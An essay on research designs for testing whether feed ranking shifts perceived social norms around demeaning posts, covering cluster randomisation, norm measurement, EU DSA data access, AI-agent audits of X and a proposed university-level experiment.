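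Suppose a calmer feed lowers a user's estimate of how common demeaning jokes are by 2 percentage points. If everyone in her community had this feed, they would also make fewer of these jokes, which would lower her estimate by another 3 points. An experiment that changes the feed of one member in a hundred would measure roughly the 2-point drop but not the additional 3 points.

The remedy is to randomise whole communities, but this costs a lot of precision. Members of a community tend to resemble each other, so a second member adds less information than a stranger would. The design effect measures the loss:

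design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each group and ρ (rho) is the within-group correlation, the share of all variation between people that comes from differences between groups. With 2,000 people in groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The sample therefore gives the same precision as 2,000 ÷ 3.45, or about 580, independent people.

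For an experiment with two equal halves and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect,

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(4 ÷ n) standard deviations

where n is the number of independent people. With 2,000, this is about 0.13, close to the 0.12 shift in political opinions that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. With 580, it is 0.23, so the experiment would probably miss a shift of that size.

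Adding communities increases the effective sample size much more than enlarging them. Doubling the number of communities from 40 to 80 gives the equivalent of about 1,160 independent people, while doubling their size from 50 to 100 people gives only 672. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, 40 communities of any size can never give the equivalent of more than 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800 independent people.

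Researchers can also directly measure interference, the effect of one person's feed on other people's behaviour, by changing every feed in some communities, half the feeds in others and none in the rest. If people with unchanged feeds behave differently in the communities where half the feeds changed than in those where none did, other members' feeds are the likely reason. However, some influence will always pass between the groups, because online communities overlap and much of a ranked feed comes from strangers.

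### What ranking teaches the people who post

Experiments on readers also treat the supply of posts as fixed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages and that people who post learn which ones spread, gradually changing what anyone can see. A study could therefore find that ranking doesn't change readers' beliefs even though ranking is making the whole platform worse.

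Suppose that 2% of posts would be demeaning if ranking had never existed. Over several years, authors learn what does well and raise this to 4%, and ranking boosts such posts until they fill 6% of the feed. An experiment that turns ranking off for some readers compares 6% with 4% and finds an effect of 2 points, which is half the true total of 4.

Clementson's article is a commentary about misinformation, so it doesn't measure how far ranking has changed the supply of hostile posts. But the mechanism is plausible. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reports that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn positive feedback, even when inaccurate. Brady and colleagues found a similar but small effect for outrage on Twitter.

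To measure how ranking changes what authors write, a platform could apply a different ranking rule to the posts of randomly chosen authors and track what they write for several months. But authors compete for the same places in the feed. If the new rule pushes some of the chosen authors down, authors in the comparison group move up and may also change what they write, so the comparison group no longer shows what would have happened without the experiment.

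Introducing the new rule in different language communities at randomly chosen dates would reduce this problem, because authors mostly compete with others who write in the same language. The disadvantage is that a platform has far fewer languages than authors.

### Norms may outlast the study

The experiments on real platforms lasted from ten days to about five months. If norms have tipping points, a feed could weaken a norm for a year without visibly changing behaviour, and an eleven-month study would find no effect.

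A longer study loses more participants. If 5% leave each month, only 29% remain after two years. The people most upset by hostile posts may leave first, which would make the feed look less harmful than it is. Platforms also change their ranking while a study is running, as X did several times between August and December 2026.

The best remedy is a long-term holdback, which keeps a random group of a platform's users on an older or simpler feed. Twitter did this with 1% of its users starting in 2016. The platform's records would show what everyone saw and posted, including people who ignored the surveys, and researchers could periodically recruit new participants to replace those who left. Holding back whole communities would be better than holding back scattered individuals, who would still be influenced by people on the current feed.

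### Finding out what people think the norm is

Researchers can ask people about a norm, pay them to guess what others think, or watch what happens when someone breaks it.

Survey questions are the cheapest way to measure norms. A researcher might show people a joke about Roma people and ask how many of every 100 members of their community would find it acceptable. The question has to name the community, because people may answer differently for X users than for their coworkers. Respondents have little reason to think hard, and some will give their own opinion or an answer that makes their community look good.

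Paying participants for accurate guesses about a group's norms gives them a reason to try. To measure a descriptive norm, researchers can ask participants how many of 100 members posted a certain kind of joke last month and pay for guesses close to the figure in the platform's records. For an injunctive norm, they can compare participants' guesses about what members approve of with what members say in an anonymous survey, although members may not be honest even there.

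In 2013, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a method for measuring social norms without asking people for their private opinions. Participants rated how socially appropriate various actions were, and earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one in their group. If 55 of 100 people rate a joke "somewhat inappropriate", those 55 get the bonus. Someone who privately enjoys the joke but expects others to object has the best chance of a bonus if she gives the rating she expects from them.

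The method measures a shared belief, which can be wrong about what people privately think. Researchers would have to ask for private opinions too to detect pluralistic ignorance. Participants might also agree on the official rule, such as a platform's ban on slurs, even when everyone knows nobody enforces it.

Observed sanctions, such as critical replies, blocks and reports, show whether people act on their disapproval. But ranking affects who sees a post. If the software shows a joke to 1,000 of the author's fans, it might get 2 objections, and if it shows it to 1,000 randomly chosen members, it might get 20. The norm is the same in both cases. A platform could correct for this by showing a few existing posts to a random sample of members and counting objections per thousand viewers. Sanctions are also rare where a norm is so strong that hardly anyone breaks it, so a low count can mean either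 strong agreement or indifference.

A result found with all three methods would be much more convincing than one found only in a survey, because the methods fail in different ways.

### Who decides what is demeaning

Researchers have to label marginalising posts before they can count them, and standard software misses many. *Misogyny by Design* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes research by Meedan, which worked with organisations in Kenya, Jordan and West Africa to collect examples of abuse from the communities that experience it. The better of two off-the-shelf models detected 54% of the relevant examples in Swahili. A model trained on the new collection detected 75%, with only slightly more false alarms.

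A classifier that misses about half of the demeaning posts can still measure amplification accurately if it misses the same share in each feed. If a ranked feed contains 60 demeaning posts and the baseline contains 40, a classifier that finds 54% of each will count about 32 and 22, and the ratio will still be roughly 1.5. But if the ranked feed contains more coded jokes, the classifier might find 40% of the demeaning posts there and 60% in the baseline. It would then count 24 in each and detect no amplification. Researchers should therefore check the classifier's errors separately for each feed.

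People also disagree about labels, and a majority vote can hide this. If two of ten annotators are Roma, and both of them and one other annotator consider a post demeaning, the post still counts as harmless by seven votes to three.

Some abuse also fits badly into the usual categories. In a study also cited by Tech and Social Cohesion, the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh analysed nearly 59,000 Arabic-language posts and found that people often degrade women to attack men. An annotator who looks only at the target of the insult might not count such a post as misogyny.

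The best available remedy is for researchers to recruit enough annotators from the affected group, publish their labels separately and test whether the result depends on whose labels they use. Members of a group also disagree with each other, so two Roma annotators aren't enough to establish what is demeaning to Roma people.

### Getting data from the platforms

Most of these remedies need data that only platforms hold, and researchers have lost some of their tools for getting it. Twitter withdrew its free research API, which let researchers' software request data, in 2023, according to Boutopoulou (2026) in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. In Britain, an expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers, according to Gardener (2026) in *Taskforce publishes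 final report on improving access to social media data*.

The EU's DSA gives researchers a legal route instead. It applies to platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. Reddit joined the list in August 2026, which could help with research on norms because Reddit consists of separate communities. Article 40 of the law covers two kinds of data:

- **Public data**, such as posts that anyone can see. Researchers apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12).
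- **Non-public data**, such as records of which posts appeared on whose screen. Researchers apply to a national regulator under Article 40(4).

To get access to non-public platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers must belong to a research institution, study the "systemic risks" named in the law and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). These risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, so a study of how ranking affects a minority could qualify. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most cases because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. In its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough.

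The portal for requesting data under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act opened in October 2025. Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026, but nobody had obtained data, according to Brandstätter (2026) in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. Regulators had still not approved any requests by 16 September, according to a talk that day by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

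In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a team of researchers describes applying for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator told them that they had failed on five of seven points, including proof that they were researchers and that they were independent of commercial interests. Two of them had already taken part in a pilot of the access procedure, so unfamiliarity with the rules doesn't seem to explain the failure.

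Access to public data depends heavily on the platform. Bruns reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The European Commission has fined X under the DSA, partly over data access. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* explains that the Commission objected to X charging for access without offering researchers an alternative. The Commission also ruled that platforms can't refuse public data just because an applicant has no institution, and that the law doesn't require applicants to live in the EU. Democracy Reporting International (2025) reviewed access to seven companies' platforms and found that significant barriers remained.

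Platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as lengthy and often hard to understand. The platforms' own experiments would be more useful for research on norms. Platforms constantly test changes to their feeds on random groups of users, and Bruns notes that researchers have asked for data from these tests. The data could contain years of evidence on how ranking affects what people post, though not on what people think others approve of.

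### AI agents as auditors

Researchers who can't get data from inside a platform can use AI agents to observe it from outside. An agent reads each post and decides how to react, whereas an ordinary test account follows a script.

Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 agents on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. They wrote 14 personas by combining census data, such as age, race and education, with political types from the Pew Research Center, and assigned each persona to 80 accounts. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the persona. It chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, then decided whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each account had eight sessions a day, each about ten minutes long, with half in the ranked feed and half in the chronological one.

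X's ranked feed amplified toxic posts by 39% overall, but the effect varied greatly with the agents' politics. The feed amplified these posts by 80% for left-leaning agents and had no detectable effect on them for right-leaning ones.

The researchers also varied the profile information available to X while keeping each persona's behaviour the same. Of each persona's 80 accounts, 20 kept the original profile, 20 had a different location, 20 a different age and 20 a name suggesting a different gender. On average, these changes had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

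The effects differed between personas. Of 252 separate estimates, 26 were statistically significant, about twice the 13 or so expected by chance. X may therefore respond to the same signal in opposite ways for different users, but the researchers treat this part of the study as exploratory.

The experiment did not vary race, although race was part of each persona, so it can't show whether X treats Black and white users differently. A similar design could test this, for example by giving half of the accounts names that X might associate with a minority.

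Morosini and colleagues validated their software's political and polarisation labels against 200 tweets labelled by hand. If those tweets were typical of the chronological feed, about 28 would have been polarising. A sample of 28 is large enough to reveal a badly broken classifier, but too small to check how well it recognises racial conflict in particular.

This check covered the labels but not the agents' behaviour. The researchers argue that agents don't have to behave exactly like people, as long as they act consistently and realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds. That is reasonable for comparing profiles, since any quirks of GPT-4o affect both sides equally. The argument is weaker for the amplification figures, because if GPT-4o likes posts that a person wouldn't, X could show the agents an unusual feed in response.

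The number of accounts also makes the study look bigger than it is. Eighty accounts with the same persona behave alike, so the sample contains only 14 kinds of user. The researchers allowed for this, and their plausible range for the amplification of toxic posts is wide, from 14% to 70%. Adding new personas would improve the estimate more than adding accounts with the same ones.

Scripted accounts remain useful for narrow questions. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days. In each pair, one account posed as a minor and the other as an adult with the same interests. Software labelled the 7,095 videos they received. The study was about advertising, but the same method could test whether changing only the name on a profile leads to more anti-Muslim videos.

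Neither kind of account can replace human participants in research on norms, because an agent can record what a feed contains but has no community whose approval it could misjudge.

### A study that would test all four links

The following design would measure exposure, perceived norms, posting and offline behaviour. It uses universities because students at the same university often follow one another online and also meet in person. The sample is 240 universities in several European countries, and at each one a pilot survey must first find that most students object to demeaning jokes about minorities.

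The study randomly assigns universities to two treatments:

| | Usual ranking | Reduced amplification |
|---|---|---|
| No survey results | 60 universities | 60 universities |
| Survey results shown | 60 universities | 60 universities |

Under reduced amplification, the platform ranks posts as usual but shows marginalising ones no more often than a random selection from the same candidates would. This condition applies to every student who doesn't opt out, so the study also captures effects that reach students through other people. The study adds no hateful posts to anyone's feed.

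In the second treatment, students see each month how many others at their university object to such jokes. This changes their beliefs about the norm without changing the posts they see. If they then post differently, perceived norms are probably the reason. The experiments with simulated feeds couldn't establish whether perceived norms were behind changes in posting.

The researchers would measure each link separately:

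| Link | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Marginalising posts per 100 seen on any device, labelled by members of the groups concerned |
| Perceived norms | Paid guesses about what other students do and accept, on the platform and on campus |
| Posting | What students write, like and object to, including objections per 1,000 viewers |
| Life offline | Replies to matched enquiries about rooms in shared flats, which differ only in the ethnicity the sender's name suggests |

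The study would last 27 months, with three months of measurement before the treatments, 18 months of treatment and six months of follow-up. Researchers would collect paid guesses every three months to see whether beliefs about the platform change before beliefs about the campus. They would also track new students arriving each autumn to see whether newcomers pick up the norm.

If 50 students at each university complete the surveys, the sample is 12,000 people. At a within-group correlation of 0.05, this gives the same statistical precision as about 3,480 independent people, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.1 standard deviations. If 40% drop out, the researchers would have to recruit 20,000.

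The offline test is weaker because, even with 40 room enquiries per university, it could detect only changes of about six percentage points or more in the gap between reply rates. Fewer enquiries or strong similarities within universities would make it less sensitive. The design also misses most of the supply problem, because national influencers would have little reason to change what they write for students at 120 universities. Measuring that would take a separate experiment on authors.

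The platform would have to agree to take part, because Article 40 lets researchers request data but not change a feed. Researchers could build the feeds themselves on Bluesky, but they might struggle to find 240 universities with enough students who use it and follow one another.
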